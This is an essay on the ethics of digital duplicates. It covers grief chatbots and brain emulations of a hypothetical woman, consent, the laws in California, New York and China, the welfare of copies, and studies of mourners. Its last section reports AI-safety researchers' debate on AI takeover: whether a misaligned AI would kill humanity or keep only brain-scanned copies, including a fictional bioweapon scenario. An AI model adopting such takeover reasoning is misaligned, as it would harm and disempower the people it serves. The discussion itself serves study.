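In *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people*, Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026) propose a newer framework for judging duplicates use by use, as tools for particular contexts instead of general-purpose technologies. The two-tier framework is grounded in harm and proportionality, supported by four values: permission to use the information, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. The weight of these values can differ between, say, medicine and entertainment. The paper has 23 authors, including Nyholm, and an earlier version, *Beyond Deepfakes*, came out of a meeting of experts in Singapore in September 2025.

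This approach would probably allow Mara's chatbot to have Sunday conversations with her daughter, where little can go wrong. If a hospital wanted to ask the chatbot whether a relative of Mara's should have an operation, a made-up answer could do much more damage, so the hospital would need far better evidence that the chatbot was accurate. If a museum wanted to let visitors use it, access would matter more, because the letters contain things Mara told only her family.

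Weighing harms and values case by case also makes it easier to justify copying people who never gave permission. A historian's duplicate of a medieval monk fails Danaher and Nyholm's consent condition, though they would make an exception for someone so long dead. Under a proportionality framework, the monk's lack of consent could count for little. The disadvantage is that two careful people could weigh the same facts and disagree, whereas it is easy to check whether consent was given.

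### The agreement with Daniel Dennett

The language model that experts often mistook for Daniel Dennett was covered by an unusually clear agreement. Karpus and Strasser report that Dennett gave explicit consent, that no third party was to have access to the model, and that it was not to be kept after his death. The team deleted it when he died in 2024.

Dennett called artificial people counterfeits and wanted governments to outlaw making them, yet he agreed to one controlled experiment with the technology. So a person's general opinion of copies is a poor guide to what they would permit. Mara might have laughed at a television programme about griefbots and still wanted one for her granddaughter, or the reverse.

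The most useful part of the agreement was the end date. Because the model could not outlast Dennett, his consent never had to cover a period when he could not withdraw it. Mara's chatbot is meant to be used after her death, when she can no longer withdraw her consent.

The Dennett team also had an easier job than a company would. They were academics with one research model, which had no paying customers and no family who had spent years talking to it. But a company could still borrow terms from the agreement. Mara could have approved the chatbot for five years, for named relatives only, with her daughter free to end it sooner. The company would then have to delete it even if the family had grown fond of it, which is a good reason to tell them the end date at the start.

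### People who were never asked

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Beloved Afterlives*, examined the public pages of 93 services, including memorial sites for people and pets and tools for copying a voice or a personality. To establish who the copy represented and whether that person had agreed, 53 relied on the word of whoever uploaded the material, and another 12 were unclear. Only 14 prominently featured people recording or creating their own copies while alive. One researcher did the main coding, and some services may have private checks that their public pages don't mention. But a brother without an account who wants to find out who authorised a copy of his sister can check only those pages.

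Shi and DiFranzo describe two cases that differ in what is known about the original's consent. James Vlahos built his "Dadbot" from about twelve hours of interviews with his dying father, who took part knowingly. Joshua Barbeau used old messages from his dead fiancée, Jessica Pereira, to set up a chatbot that wrote new messages in her style, and there is no public record that she had agreed to this. Barbeau may have been the person best able to judge whether the chatbot sounded like her, but knowing her well did not give him her permission.

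Some people would say that nobody can wrong the dead. Epicurus argued that death can't harm us, because we no longer exist once it comes. By the same reasoning, an unwanted chatbot can't harm Mara, who no longer exists.

One reply is that the person wronged is the living Mara, who had wishes about what would happen after her death. If you promise a dying friend that you will burn her diaries but sell them after she dies, most people would say you have wronged her, although she never finds out. Living people can also be wronged without discovering it, as when a lodger secretly reads their post. Zohny notes that if a person's welfare consists in having their preferences satisfied, events after their death can affect it. People who think welfare consists only in experiences will reject this, but they still have a reason to respect Mara's wishes, because living people would worry if they knew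 that everyone ignored such wishes after someone died.

Zohny adds that a company could use a duplicate in advertising, as one did when it altered film of Fred Astaire to show him dancing with a vacuum cleaner, or could change the political views the duplicate expresses. Because a duplicate might last forever, Zohny thinks the harm to the person could be unlimited. That seems too strong. Mara's interest in her reputation probably fades as the people who knew her die, and if misuse can keep making her life worse for centuries, good use should be able to keep improving it. Zohny argues more convincingly that anyone who agrees to a duplicate accepts risks that nobody can list in advance, and that they won't be there to object.

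Danaher and Nyholm suggest that anyone could copy a person once a waiting period after death has passed, much as copyright often expires about 70 years after the author dies. Karpus and Strasser find this tenable, but think people have a stronger claim to a say if duplicates really do extend a small part of them. For chatbots, the waiting period is a sensible compromise, since a great-grandson who builds one from three letters and a parish register is unlikely to wrong a woman who died in 1890.

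Letting a person's instructions expire over time works badly for emulations. Suppose Mara had her brain preserved on the condition that nobody ever edit it, and technicians first ran an emulation 150 years later. On some views of identity, the emulation would be Mara. It would be strange if her instructions expired while she was in storage, just before they began to matter.

### Changes of mind and what she would have wanted

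Suppose Mara signed the company's consent form but told a nurse in her last week, "I don't want that thing talking to my family." Withdrawing consent should take less formality than giving it. If the nurse misunderstood her, the family loses a chatbot that Mara would have liked them to have. If the nurse understood her and the company keeps the chatbot anyway, it will speak for Mara every Sunday against her will.

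The question is harder if Mara was confused. *Non-death loss and GenAI*, which discusses chatbots that imitate living people as they were before an illness such as dementia, recommends consent from both the person and their carer, with periodic reassessment. It recommends restricting use where the person never agreed and nobody can validly decide for them. This doesn't resolve the conflict if Mara clearly agreed when well and clearly objected when ill. Her earlier decision was better informed, but the later Mara had to hear her own voice coming from a tablet. Her family could switch the copy off while she was alive and decide after her death how much weight to give her objection.

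When someone left no instructions, or only vague ones, her relatives can ask about consent on reflection, meaning what she would have accepted if she had been informed and had time to think. This is different from asking what would be good for her or what they would like. If Mara had burned her old diaries and hated hearing recordings of herself, her family should conclude that she would have refused a copy, even if they were sure that refusing would have been a mistake.

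Franz Kafka is the classic difficult case. He told his friend Max Brod to burn his unpublished manuscripts, but Brod published them. Brod said in his defense that he had told Kafka he would refuse, and that Kafka would have chosen another executor if he really wanted them burned. This is the right sort of argument, even if it doesn't convince everyone, because it is based on evidence about Kafka's own wishes. Millions of readers are glad to have *The Trial*, but that isn't evidence of what Kafka would have accepted.

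The family should not ask the chatbot. If Mara never wrote about being copied, its answer will be a guess, and the company could have instructed it to sound pleased.

### Relatives who disagree

Mara's consent doesn't cover the other people who appear in her letters. If she wrote to her sister about the sister's divorce, Mara could agree to let a chatbot use her own secrets, but she had no authority to give away her sister's.

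The original's consent also cannot oblige anyone to use the copy. Shi and DiFranzo describe Michael Bommer, who had terminal cancer and recorded 300 phrases so that the company Eternos could imitate his voice. He welcomed the project, but his wife was unsure whether she would use the copy. According to a German news report, it was to belong to her, and she could decide whether to delete it. That seems a good arrangement, because not using such a program doesn't mean a widow has forgotten her husband.

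In March 2024, a synthetic video made by strangers showed Qiao Renliang, a dead Chinese celebrity, greeting his fans. It reached people who had never looked for it. His father said that nobody had consulted the family, and he asked for the video to be removed. He had to find a way to object himself. Of the 93 services in the audit, 82 gave little or no specific information about how someone could object.

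Shi and DiFranzo suggest that people affected by a copy should be able to ask for notice, a review, a correction or the removal of particular material, without each having a full veto. Spitale and Germani (2025), in *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, propose stricter conditions, including that the dead person intended the copy, that consent is mutual, and that the family or estate looks after the copy. If Mara's son wanted the chatbot gone and her daughter wanted to keep it, a review could remove his letters and leave hers. But if he objected to any machine speaking as his mother, removing his letters wouldn't help. The best guide would then be what Mara wanted. If nobody knows, there is a case for not making the chatbot, because her daughter can still read the letters without it.

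### What the copy's approval is worth

Suppose technicians made Mara's emulation without asking her, and when it wakes it says, "I'm so glad you did this." The custodian may take this as Mara's permission, given after the fact.

The emulation probably shares Mara's view of uploading, so its approval is some evidence about what she thought. But someone who would have refused may also be glad to exist once she has woken up and seen her granddaughter. Suppose her daughter initially thinks there is a 60% chance that Mara would have agreed on reflection. An emulation of a willing Mara would approve 95% of the time, and an emulation of an unwilling Mara 70% of the time. After hearing a yes, her daughter should raise her estimate to

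(0.60 × 0.95) / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.70) ≈ 0.67

If the emulation objects instead, her estimate should fall to

(0.60 × 0.05) / (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.30) = 0.20

These percentages are invented, but as long as most emulations would be glad to exist, an objection is much stronger evidence than approval. A custodian who records every thank-you but treats every complaint as a fault in the scan is therefore relying on the weaker evidence.

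The always-content emulation gives no evidence, because it would approve no matter what Mara had wanted. To get a better answer, the technicians have to ask the unedited emulation before they change anything. If it refuses the edit, they can't cite the edited version's later happiness as its consent.

Later approval, even if sincere, doesn't supply consent that was missing at the time. A patient who thanks a surgeon for operating without permission still never gave permission. If the emulation is Mara, she can forgive the technicians and agree to keep running. If it is someone new, it can agree to keep running but has no authority to forgive them on Mara's behalf.

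### What the law protects

American state law mostly treats a dead person's likeness as something that other people can own. AGORA's *California AB 1836* (2024) makes anyone who distributes a digital replica of a dead personality's voice or likeness in a film or recording without the rights holder's consent liable for at least $10,000. It exempts news, satire, scholarship and some biographical works. The rights last for 70 years after death, and people can sell them or leave them in a will.

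If the dead person didn't assign the rights, California gives them to the family, and people holding more than half of the rights must agree to a replica. Suppose a singer leaves a husband and two children. The husband holds one half and each child a quarter. He and one child can authorise a replica even if the other child objects, but he can't do it alone, and the children can't do it without him. The rule determines who may sign a contract, but it doesn't require anyone to ask what the singer would have wanted.

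Until December 2025, New York law made people liable for using a dead performer's replica only if the public was likely to be deceived, so they could avoid liability with a clear notice that nobody had authorised it. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2025) removed the deception requirement. Liability now depends on whether the user knew that the replica was unauthorised, so the law gives heirs control as well as protecting audiences from being misled. The change took effect as soon as it was enacted, according to Mondaq's *New York Legislation Requires Disclosure on AI Generated Performers in Advertising*.

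Neither law would protect Mara much. California's covers people whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died or because they died, and New York's rule on replicas covers professional performers. Both define a replica by voice or appearance, so a chatbot that only writes is not covered, however much of her private life it contains. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, who works on the ethics of duplicates, says in sciencenews.dk's *Digital doppelgängers may extend lifespan* that nothing in the law currently stops people from making a personalised language model without consent. That is close to true for ordinary people, but a little too broad, since Mara's estate would normally own the copyright in her letters.

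Other proposals would reach further. The NO FAKES Act, introduced in the US Congress in April 2025, proposed a national right over realistic replicas of anyone's voice or likeness, including for a time after death. Denmark's government proposed a similar right that year, lasting 50 years after death. According to MultiState's *Digital Replica Legislation in 2026 Expands Right of Publicity*, several American states have considered protection for as long as 100 years. These proposals also cover a person's appearance and voice, but not what can be learned from their letters.

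Privacy law's protection often ends when a person dies. The European Union's data protection regulation doesn't cover dead people's data, although member states can add their own rules. If Mara's sister is alive, she might be able to object to the chatbot's use of her own divorce when Mara's estate could not.

Chinese law comes closer to protecting dignity. The civil code lets close relatives sue over harm to a dead person's name, likeness, reputation or privacy, whether or not the person was famous. Rules from 2022 and 2025 also require labels on synthetic media. In December 2025, the country's internet regulator proposed rules for human-like AI services that would stop companies from simulating the relatives of elderly users. That ban would protect the user instead of the person copied, and would apply even if the relative had agreed.

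None of these rules treats a copy as the person. California and New York define a digital replica as something in which the real individual did not perform or appear, or in which someone fundamentally altered their performance. Heirs hold the rights only because the person is legally dead. Some states are going further. JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) describes bills that generally prevent AI from having legal status or counting as a person, one of which had passed Tennessee's legislature by April 2026. If courts applied such a law to emulations, a conscious emulation of Mara could not sue to stop its own deletion, even if it was Mara.

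## What is owed to the copy and to the bereaved

Suppose the custodian of Mara's emulation wants to switch it off over Christmas to save electricity. Her daughter can object without first deciding whether the emulation is her mother. If it is conscious and can suffer, it is a moral patient, and people owe it the same decent treatment they owe a stranger. If it is also Mara, they may owe it more, such as ownership of her house.

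### Looking after a copy that can suffer

A paused emulation feels nothing, so the pause itself can't hurt, but the emulation can still lose a great deal. If the custodian restarted it after eight years, it would remember reading to Mara's granddaughter as if it had happened the night before, and find her at university. The custodian should ask the emulation before pausing it and agree with it on a restart date. Without a date, a pause differs from deletion mainly in that someone could still reverse it.

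Deleting the only file of a conscious emulation looks like killing, and Mara's instructions can't change that. She could sensibly agree to have a company delete her chatbot after five years. But if the emulation is someone new, she had no right to decide when it would die. If it is Mara, it can change its mind, as living people do about their wills.

The emulation may also get tired of being Mara for other people. After five years it might have taken up the cello, dropped two of her friends and chosen another name. If the daughter pays for its electricity because she wants to talk to her mother, the emulation has a strong reason to hide these changes. Its funding shouldn't depend on how well it acts like Mara.

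A custodian might prefer to edit the emulation so that it enjoys the part. But an emulation that is cheerful whatever happens can't warn anyone that its custodian is mistreating it, though someone who thinks welfare is simply pleasure could still see the edit as a kindness. If the emulation is miserable, the custodian should first change whatever is causing the misery, and then perhaps offer it a small edit that it is free to refuse, as a doctor might offer a drug.

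### Dying with a backup

Deletion is harder to judge when an older version of the file exists. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), Schwitzgebel imagines a conscious, humanlike AI called Shriya who backs herself up once a year. She dies in a parachuting accident, and a week later a new robot body wakes up with her backup from five months earlier. Shriya-2 feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke up in August, and she will have to retake her knitting course. Schwitzgebel compares Shriya's death to that of a video-game character who goes back to a save point.

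Schwitzgebel then considers older backups. If Shriya's last backup were ten years old, she would lose a decade. If it dated from when she was five, the restored child would probably grow into a very different person, and the accident would be much more like an ordinary death. He suggests that death and being the same person might both become matters of degree.

Many customs depend on a sharper line between the same person and a different one. In July, the original Shriya promised to give lectures in China. Shriya-2 doesn't remember the promise and dreads the lectures. Schwitzgebel thinks she should perhaps keep the promise if the backup is five months old, but maybe not if it is five years old. He also asks whether killing someone with a ten-day-old backup is murder, and whether firefighters should rescue two humans before two AI people who have backups. He thinks they probably should, but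 if people who can't be restored always come first, AI people won't have fully equal rights.

If Shriya committed a crime in July, Shriya-2 could point out that nobody would blame her for it if someone had started her in March, in a second body. The only difference is that someone started her later. One reader of Schwitzgebel's essay replied that if restored people escaped punishment, anyone who didn't mind being restored could commit a crime and then go back to a backup. That is a good reason for a rule making restored people liable, but it doesn't show that Shriya-2 did anything wrong.

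Shriya-2's defence also makes the accident seem worse. If both Shriyas had been living side by side since March, the parachutist's fall would have killed one of two people, and nobody would have called it amnesia. It is hard to see why keeping Shriya-2 in storage instead should make the fall less bad for the parachutist. Someone who agrees with Parfit may answer that the fall is less bad for her because most of what mattered to her continues in Shriya-2. But that depends on his disputed view of survival, so a custodian shouldn't treat a backup as permission to delete.

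Backups are still worth having. If a custodian saves the file at regular intervals, an accident at a random time destroys, on average, half an interval's worth of life, which is six months with yearly backups and twelve hours with nightly ones. Schwitzgebel thinks someone who secretly deletes Shriya's backup has wronged her even if she never needs it, because she has been at risk without knowing it.

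But backups also make some abuses easier. A custodian who insulted the emulation on Tuesday could restore Monday's file, and the emulation couldn't complain because it wouldn't remember the insult. Suppose a museum starts a fresh copy of Mara at nine every morning, has it talk to school parties about village life, and deletes it at five. Over 300 opening days, the museum has either ended 300 short lives or made one woman lose a day's memories 300 times. Neither seems acceptable without the copies' agreement, and each copy would have to know about the arrangement before it could agree.

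### Whether happy copies make up for a death

Some people would accept a death if enough happy copies followed it. Suppose Mara was still healthy when technicians scanned her, and the scan killed her. Without it, she would have lived another 20 years at 5 units of welfare a year, or 100 units. The technicians now run three emulations for 20 years each. Each gets 4 units a year, so it has 80 units over its life, and the three have 240 between them. (The numbers are invented, and nobody can measure welfare this precisely.)

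If we judge outcomes by adding up everyone's welfare, the scan was an improvement of 240 − 100 = 140 units, whether or not the copies are Mara. Three copies of Ilse, or three strangers, would have produced the same improvement if they had been equally happy.

Anyone who counts gains and losses to particular people has to settle who the copies are. If they aren't Mara, she has lost 100 units and received nothing. The copies would not have missed anything if nobody had made them, so many who take this approach count no gain for them. Others think that starting a good life benefits whoever lives it, but even then the benefit goes to someone other than Mara.

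But on Lewis's view of overlapping people, or Parfit's view of what matters, each of the three emulations could continue her life in the relevant sense. Each has 80 units of welfare where she would have had 100, so she is 20 units worse off in any one of them. If the welfare of all three counts as hers, she is 140 units better off.

| Change caused by the scan | If the copies are not Mara | If each copy continues her life |
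|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | +140 | +140 |
| Mara's welfare | −100 | −20 along any one continuation, +140 if all three count |
| Other people's welfare | 0, or +240 if being created can benefit someone | 0 |

Adding the three together is questionable, because nobody enjoys all 240 units. Still, if Parfit was right about division, the two extra lives don't make her prospect worse.

The copies' happiness therefore compensates Mara only if their lives are in some sense hers. Anyone who says it makes up for her death regardless has to accept that people are replaceable, including the copies. If one emulation has 3 units of welfare a year, the custodian could raise the total by deleting it and starting another with 4. Someone who adds up welfare may object that this would frighten the other emulations, but the custodian could avoid that by not telling them.

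The Mara whose daughter met the custodian had died before anyone scanned her brain. The technicians took no years of life from her, so they have no death to make up for. The remaining question is whether making new happy beings is good in itself. *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking* (Pettersson, 2013) describes a common intuition that creating people is morally neutral if their welfare falls within a certain range, but not if it falls outside that range.

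Pettersson argues that it is hard to formulate the idea of a neutral range for social policy choices without implying that there are moral reasons to favor an empty future. Suppose a company makes 100 emulations. Ninety-nine have lives in the neutral range, which add nothing to the total, but a faulty scan leaves the last in constant pain, at −50. The total is then −50, compared with 0 if the company makes no emulations, so making none would be better. The same calculation applies to having children.

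### The case against making copies at all

Some people accept that conclusion. Antinatalists think it is wrong to have children. Two of them, the philosopher Matti Häyry and the podcaster Amanda Sukenick, responded to Iglesias and colleagues in the commentary *Digital Doppelgängers Cannot Be Ethically Created* (2025), which draws on their earlier work about procreation.

The best-known antinatalist argument is David Benatar's. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it. He concludes that it is better never to create anyone, since everyone who exists suffers some real harm. Häyry and Sukenick, in *Imposing a Lifestyle*, are not convinced enough by this argument or by the usual ones from quality of life, risk and lack of consent. They propose instead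 that parents impose a way of life on their children.

That charge seems even stronger against making copies. A baby at least grows into a life it can partly shape. Mara's emulation would wake up on somebody else's computer with a dead woman's memories and a family waiting to talk to it. Its maker would have chosen its home and its past, and perhaps its job.

But the argument doesn't apply to every copy. If Mara's chatbot isn't conscious, creating it imposes nothing on it, so any objection has to concern Mara or her family. If the emulation is Mara, starting it resembles reviving a patient more than having a child.

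If the emulation is conscious and someone new, its makers would have seventy years of evidence about whether someone with its temperament is glad to exist, while parents can only guess about their child. If Mara loved being alive, her emulation may well feel the same. The evidence is weaker if she mostly loved her garden, since the emulation wouldn't have one. A custodian could also lighten the imposition by letting the emulation choose its work and stop running if it wished, although a copy that loves Mara's granddaughter might find it hard to leave.

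Häyry's other work suggests that the strongest objection is to copies that suffer, not to copying itself. *Virtual reality as an alternative to reproduction* (Häyry, 2025) starts from two rules: don't contribute to suffering, and don't make a self-conscious species extinct without its consent. These rules conflict because all sentient beings suffer, so ending suffering means ending reproduction. Häyry thinks uploading people into a virtual world without suffering would resolve the conflict in principle, though it faces practical and theoretical difficulties.

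The always-content emulation might escape the objection, but only if losing the ability to grieve isn't itself a harm. Gould, in *Future minds and a new challenge to anti-natalism*, raised the possibility of future minds that are not harmed by existing, and suggested that humanity might have to continue until they emerge. In reply, *Future minds are not a challenge to anti-natalism* (2023) points out that on Benatar's argument, any harm at all makes it wrong to create someone. On that argument, it would be wrong to create a plain emulation that had even one toothache.

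Most people will think that an argument which forbids creating a happy life because of a toothache is mistaken. They can still accept the more modest rule that we should delay creating a life if waiting would avoid serious suffering. *Liberal Utilitarianism—Yes, But for Whom?* discusses a couple whose child will be sick for life if they conceive now, but who could wait a month. Similarly, if the present scanner would leave an emulation in pain and a better one is a year away, the technicians should wait. Mara's brain can be scanned later, provided someone keeps it properly preserved.

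### What users of grief chatbots report

Grieving people already talk to chatbots, and researchers have begun to ask them about the experience. Manning and colleagues published a study in June 2026, with Jed Brubaker as senior author, in which 16 people each tried a first-person and a third-person chatbot. CU Boulder's *If you could chat with an AI ghost* reports that all of them said afterwards they would use the technology again. One woman said she was getting the closure she had badly needed.

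Participants cared more about tone than about facts. They tolerated vague or wrong details, but one man couldn't get back into the conversation after his stepfather's chatbot greeted him in a way his stepfather never would have. Several people called the third-person version "grandpa" or "grandma", even though it was only describing their grandparent. According to the university's account, participants preferred the first-person version across the board, but the paper's results are more mixed. One woman preferred the third-person version because it felt less like an impersonation. Another found it more like her grandmother, who tended to speak in monologues.

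Many also worried about long-term use. One man doubted he would like the person he'd become if he used it all the time. More often, people worried about someone else, such as a brother who was still asking months later why a relative had done this to him.

The conditions were fairly gentle. Ten of the 16 participants chose a grandparent, nobody chose a husband, wife or child, and only two had lost the person within the past year. A researcher checked every reply before sending it, which took 60 to 90 seconds, and another stayed on the call. The team interviewed people about the experience but didn't measure their grief before and after, so the study can't show whether anyone grieved better a month later.

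Li and Lan (2026), in *Remember You*, interviewed 26 people in China with much more experience, who had used such a chatbot for between one month and two years. Many found it a relief to have somewhere private to grieve, especially when friends told them to move on. One had felt guilty for thinking that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. After calling the chatbot she felt forgiven, though she knew it wasn't real.

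The users also supplied much of the resemblance. One told the chatbot, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." Another explained his chatbot's memory lapses by his uncle's age. Some also came to remember the dead person as gentler than they had been. The woman who corrected the chatbot of her father said she was gradually forgetting how stern he had been, because she didn't want him to be like that.

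A 2023 study led by Anna Xygkou at the University of Kent interviewed ten mourners, some of whom used a chatbot as a listener or friend rather than to simulate the dead person. Scientific American's *Can Digital Ghosts Help Us Heal?* (2025) reports that the participants rated the chatbots above even close friends. They also seemed more able to socialise, because they no longer worried about burdening anyone, though the researchers had expected them to withdraw from other people.

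All three studies probably overstate how much the chatbots help mourners in general. Their participants were willing to try the technology or had already chosen it, and Li and Lan required at least a month's use, which excluded anyone who tried it once and hated it. Muldoon describes such a reaction from Lottie Hayton, a journalist who lost both parents suddenly in 2022. She found the simulations of them distressing and felt that the clumsy imitations cheapened her real memories.

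### The missing trials

No controlled trial seems to have reported results comparing mourners who used a chatbot of the dead person with similar mourners who didn't. Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy*, see promise in using these chatbots with a therapist, for instance in the exercise where a patient speaks to an empty chair as if the dead person were in it. But they say the evidence does not yet establish that using them this way works or is safe.

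*Do We Need to "Be There" to Say Goodbye?* (Sio, Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest experiment. For ten days, 45 people recruited from Hong Kong's pet-loving communities used a messaging group to follow a story about a cat called Wong Wong, who was adopted, fell ill and died. They knew in advance that the story was scripted. The researchers then randomly assigned 15 people to each of three farewells: messages and pictures from a ceremony, a memorial website where they could leave a message and a virtual gift, or a virtual-reality funeral where they bowed and offered incense.

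People who had the website or the virtual funeral reported more closure than those who only got messages. The virtual funeral also brought stronger grief than the other formats, with no detectable advantage in closure over the website. With only 15 people in each group, Sio and colleagues can't rule out a modest difference in closure. The result gives some reason to doubt that a more lifelike farewell is always more helpful, but none of the formats included a simulated cat that could respond. The researchers also excluded anyone recently bereaved because the experiment might have upset them, whereas a trial of grief chatbots would have to include such people.

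Other kinds of help for bereaved people have far more evidence behind them. HealthDay's *Psychotherapy can improve grief disorder for bereaved persons* (2026) reports a review of 169 randomised trials, which found that individual psychotherapy can reduce grief and depression, though many of the trials had a substantial risk of bias. The treatments included support groups, medication, writing and art, but no simulations of the dead. A new trial of 126 Chinese adolescents, listed in Tundra Space's *AI-Assisted Grief-Focused Guided Narrative Writing for Subclinical Prolonged Grief Disorder* (2026), uses AI to help them write about their grief, so it won't test simulations either.

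### Comfort and belief

Nearly everyone in the interviews who found comfort also knew that the dead person wasn't there. To explain this, Hatherley and colleagues propose that users are playing make-believe, or taking part in a play where the chatbot is an actor who has studied the role. Joshua Barbeau said of the chatbot of his fiancée, "Intellectually, I know it's not really Jessica," but added that emotions are not intellectual.

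People who start out pretending that a chatbot is the dead person can come to partly believe it. Hatherley and colleagues also describe Rebecca Nolan, who was building a chatbot of her late father when she learned that her mother was dying. She was wary of the project, but part of her thought that if it worked, she wouldn't have to lose her mother as well.

Scientific American quotes the psychologist Mary-Frances O'Connor, who describes grieving as slowly learning that someone is gone while the brain still treats the relationship as everlasting. She thinks people in the first shock of a loss are the most vulnerable, since many already feel that the dead person is present. Robert Neimeyer, a therapist who worked on the 2023 study, also worries about the 7 to 10% of bereaved people who are persistently anxious about relationships. If they are right, we can learn little about those most at risk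 from the 16 people in the June study, most of whom were years past the death.

Even users who understand what the chatbot is can get the past wrong. One of Li and Lan's participants showed an old photograph to the chatbot of her grandmother. It replied that the day had been windy, and that the participant had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. The woman couldn't remember this, and began to wonder whether she had forgotten it or the chatbot had made it up. Mara's daughter could similarly come to remember a picnic that never happened, even if she never believed that the chatbot was her mother.

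Comfort is also not evidence that a copy preserves anyone. The woman who spoke of closure got it from GPT-4 and a short description, which together contained almost nothing of the person she missed. The custodian can truthfully tell Mara's daughter that many users find such chatbots comforting, but not that their comfort shows her mother is still there.

A decent company would tell her this before she paid, mark the memories that come from Mara's letters, and make it easy to stop. Undark (2024) reports that Seance AI intends its chatbot for short-term use, to give a sense of closure. Muldoon points out that most companies have a reason to want prolonged use, since they profit when a widow can't stop visiting the chatbot.

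In *Digital Doppelgängers, Grief Bots, and Transformational Challenges*, Kelley and Blumenthal-Barby (2025) worry about the longer-term effects of chatbots that imitate the dead. They think people partly work out what they have lost by grieving, so if most mourners used these chatbots, grief would change, and so might the standards by which people judged the change. A generation that had always had chatbots of its dead might not notice anything missing. Its approval would therefore be weak evidence that the change was good, though this doesn't show that the change would be bad. The custodian's choice of words also matters more, because Kelley and Blumenthal-Barby expect the way companies describe a copy's relation to the dead to affect how people mourn.

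If the chatbot isn't conscious, Mara's daughter can stop talking to it whenever she likes, and the only feelings to consider are her own and her family's. A conscious emulation would be harder to leave, even if she had decided that it wasn't her mother, because it would still be expecting her on Sunday.

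## Whether an AI that keeps only copies has preserved humanity

Until now, the custodian has been a company with copies of one woman on its computer. Suppose instead that an AI has seized control of the world and scanned every living person's brain, destroying the brain in the process. It runs the emulations on its own machines and announces that it has preserved humanity, though no human body remains.

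People who study the risks of advanced AI have argued about outcomes like this for several years. Some think a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals go badly against what its developers intended, would kill everyone if it took over. Others think it might care about people slightly, meaning that it would give up a tiny share of its resources for them, whether or not it felt anything. Both groups have to decide whether keeping people only as copies would count as sparing them.

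### Why an AI might keep copies

An AI with no concern for people could kill them without being hostile. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives several reasons in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). For example, if the AI surrounded the sun with machinery to collect its energy, the Earth would freeze. The AI might also want to stop people from building another AI that could compete with it.

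Even a slight concern for people could lead an AI to spare them, because doing so would take a tiny share of its resources. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that share in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025). He expects that an AI would probably expand its industry across the Earth and into space, killing people as a side effect unless it took steps to prevent this. Keeping them alive, perhaps in shelters, would probably delay the expansion by less than a month. Some distant galaxies would move out of reach during the delay, but Greenblatt puts the loss at well under a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth.

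An AI might care enough about people to keep copies of them but not enough to keep their bodies. Suppose keeping everyone's bodies takes one part in 10 billion of the AI's resources, keeping uploads takes one part in a trillion, and the AI will use up to one part in 100 billion on people. That is ten times what the uploads need but only a tenth of what the bodies need, so the AI scans everyone. If it were willing to use one part in a billion, it could keep the bodies too.

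The difference in resources between keeping living people and keeping only copies may be smaller than it appears. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt explained that the AI's main loss is the same either way, because it has to hold back its expansion while it gathers people up, whether into shelters or scanners. After that, he said, even giving humanity a whole star would take almost none of its resources. If he is right, an AI that kept only copies may have had a reason other than saving resources, such as wanting to trade them. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states and sell them to aliens, and one commenter pointed out that copies would suit more kinds of buyer than a living population would.

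In the darker ending of AI 2027, a fictional forecast from April 2025, only copies of people remain. An AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. Robots scan the victims' brains "for future study or revival", and the AI stores the scans in a memory bank with the genomes of animals and plants. The AI also engineers human-like creatures, which are not copies of anyone and are to humans what corgis are to wolves. They sit in offices all day approving of everything, because this satisfies some of the AI's drives.

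Those stored scans, like the unopened book of Mara's brain, may make it possible to bring people back, but nobody is alive in them. Greenblatt accepts that uploads count as dead if the AI pauses them and never restarts them. He adds that running a few would take so little of the AI's resources that it probably would if it had any motive to.

### Whether slight concern would save anyone

One commenter on Greenblatt's notes doubted that a slight concern for people would lead an AI to devote even a slight share of its resources to them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with people in it, other things being equal, but always prefer one more galaxy of something else, and even a billionth of everything it could reach might be a whole galaxy.

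Greenblatt replied that he meant a different attitude, a willingness to give up a tiny fraction of whatever one turns out to have. People often seem to have this attitude, and he thinks even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. This answers the commenter, but it also shows that "cares slightly" covers two very different attitudes, of which only the one Greenblatt describes would keep people alive. He later estimated about a 35% chance that an AI would care enough, for its own reasons, to use more than one part in 10 billion of its resources to keep people alive. He thinks other powerful beings who care about humans could give it a further motive by compensating it.

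### Whether a slightly kind AI would keep people as they are

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Soares in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* He calculated that a trillionth of humanity's resources comes to about $100 a year. Most societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Because sparing people would take so little of an AI's resources, he argued, even a tiny preference about them would decide what happened to them. He still thought a takeover had roughly a 50% chance of killing billions.

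Soares answered that an AI might well care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but that he wouldn't count it as sparing us if it built an "optimized" facsimile. He compared this to people who want to preserve the environment. If they had the power, they might also remove the suffering of wild animals, and the result would be different from the nature they had set out to protect. An AI that preserved humanity in the same way would produce something that resembled humanity but suited the AI's own tastes.

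Soares also objects to calling faithful copies survivors. He has said that most people he meets doubt that an upload would be them, and that they would call it death if an AI destroyed their bodies, stored a backup of their brains and ran it later. This is only his impression, but about twice as many philosophers in the 2020 survey called uploading death as called it survival.

Christiano thinks that even slight kindness would aim at what existing beings actually want. People who care a little about cows, he says, want the actual cows to get what they want, and wouldn't be satisfied with a field of improved cow-shaped objects. If they found that the cows hated their help, they would try something else. He agrees that the possibility of stored brains matters for an AI that would spend only a trillionth of its resources on people. At a billionth, he thinks, nobody would have to die. That fits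 Greenblatt's estimates, since a billionth would be enough for bodies.

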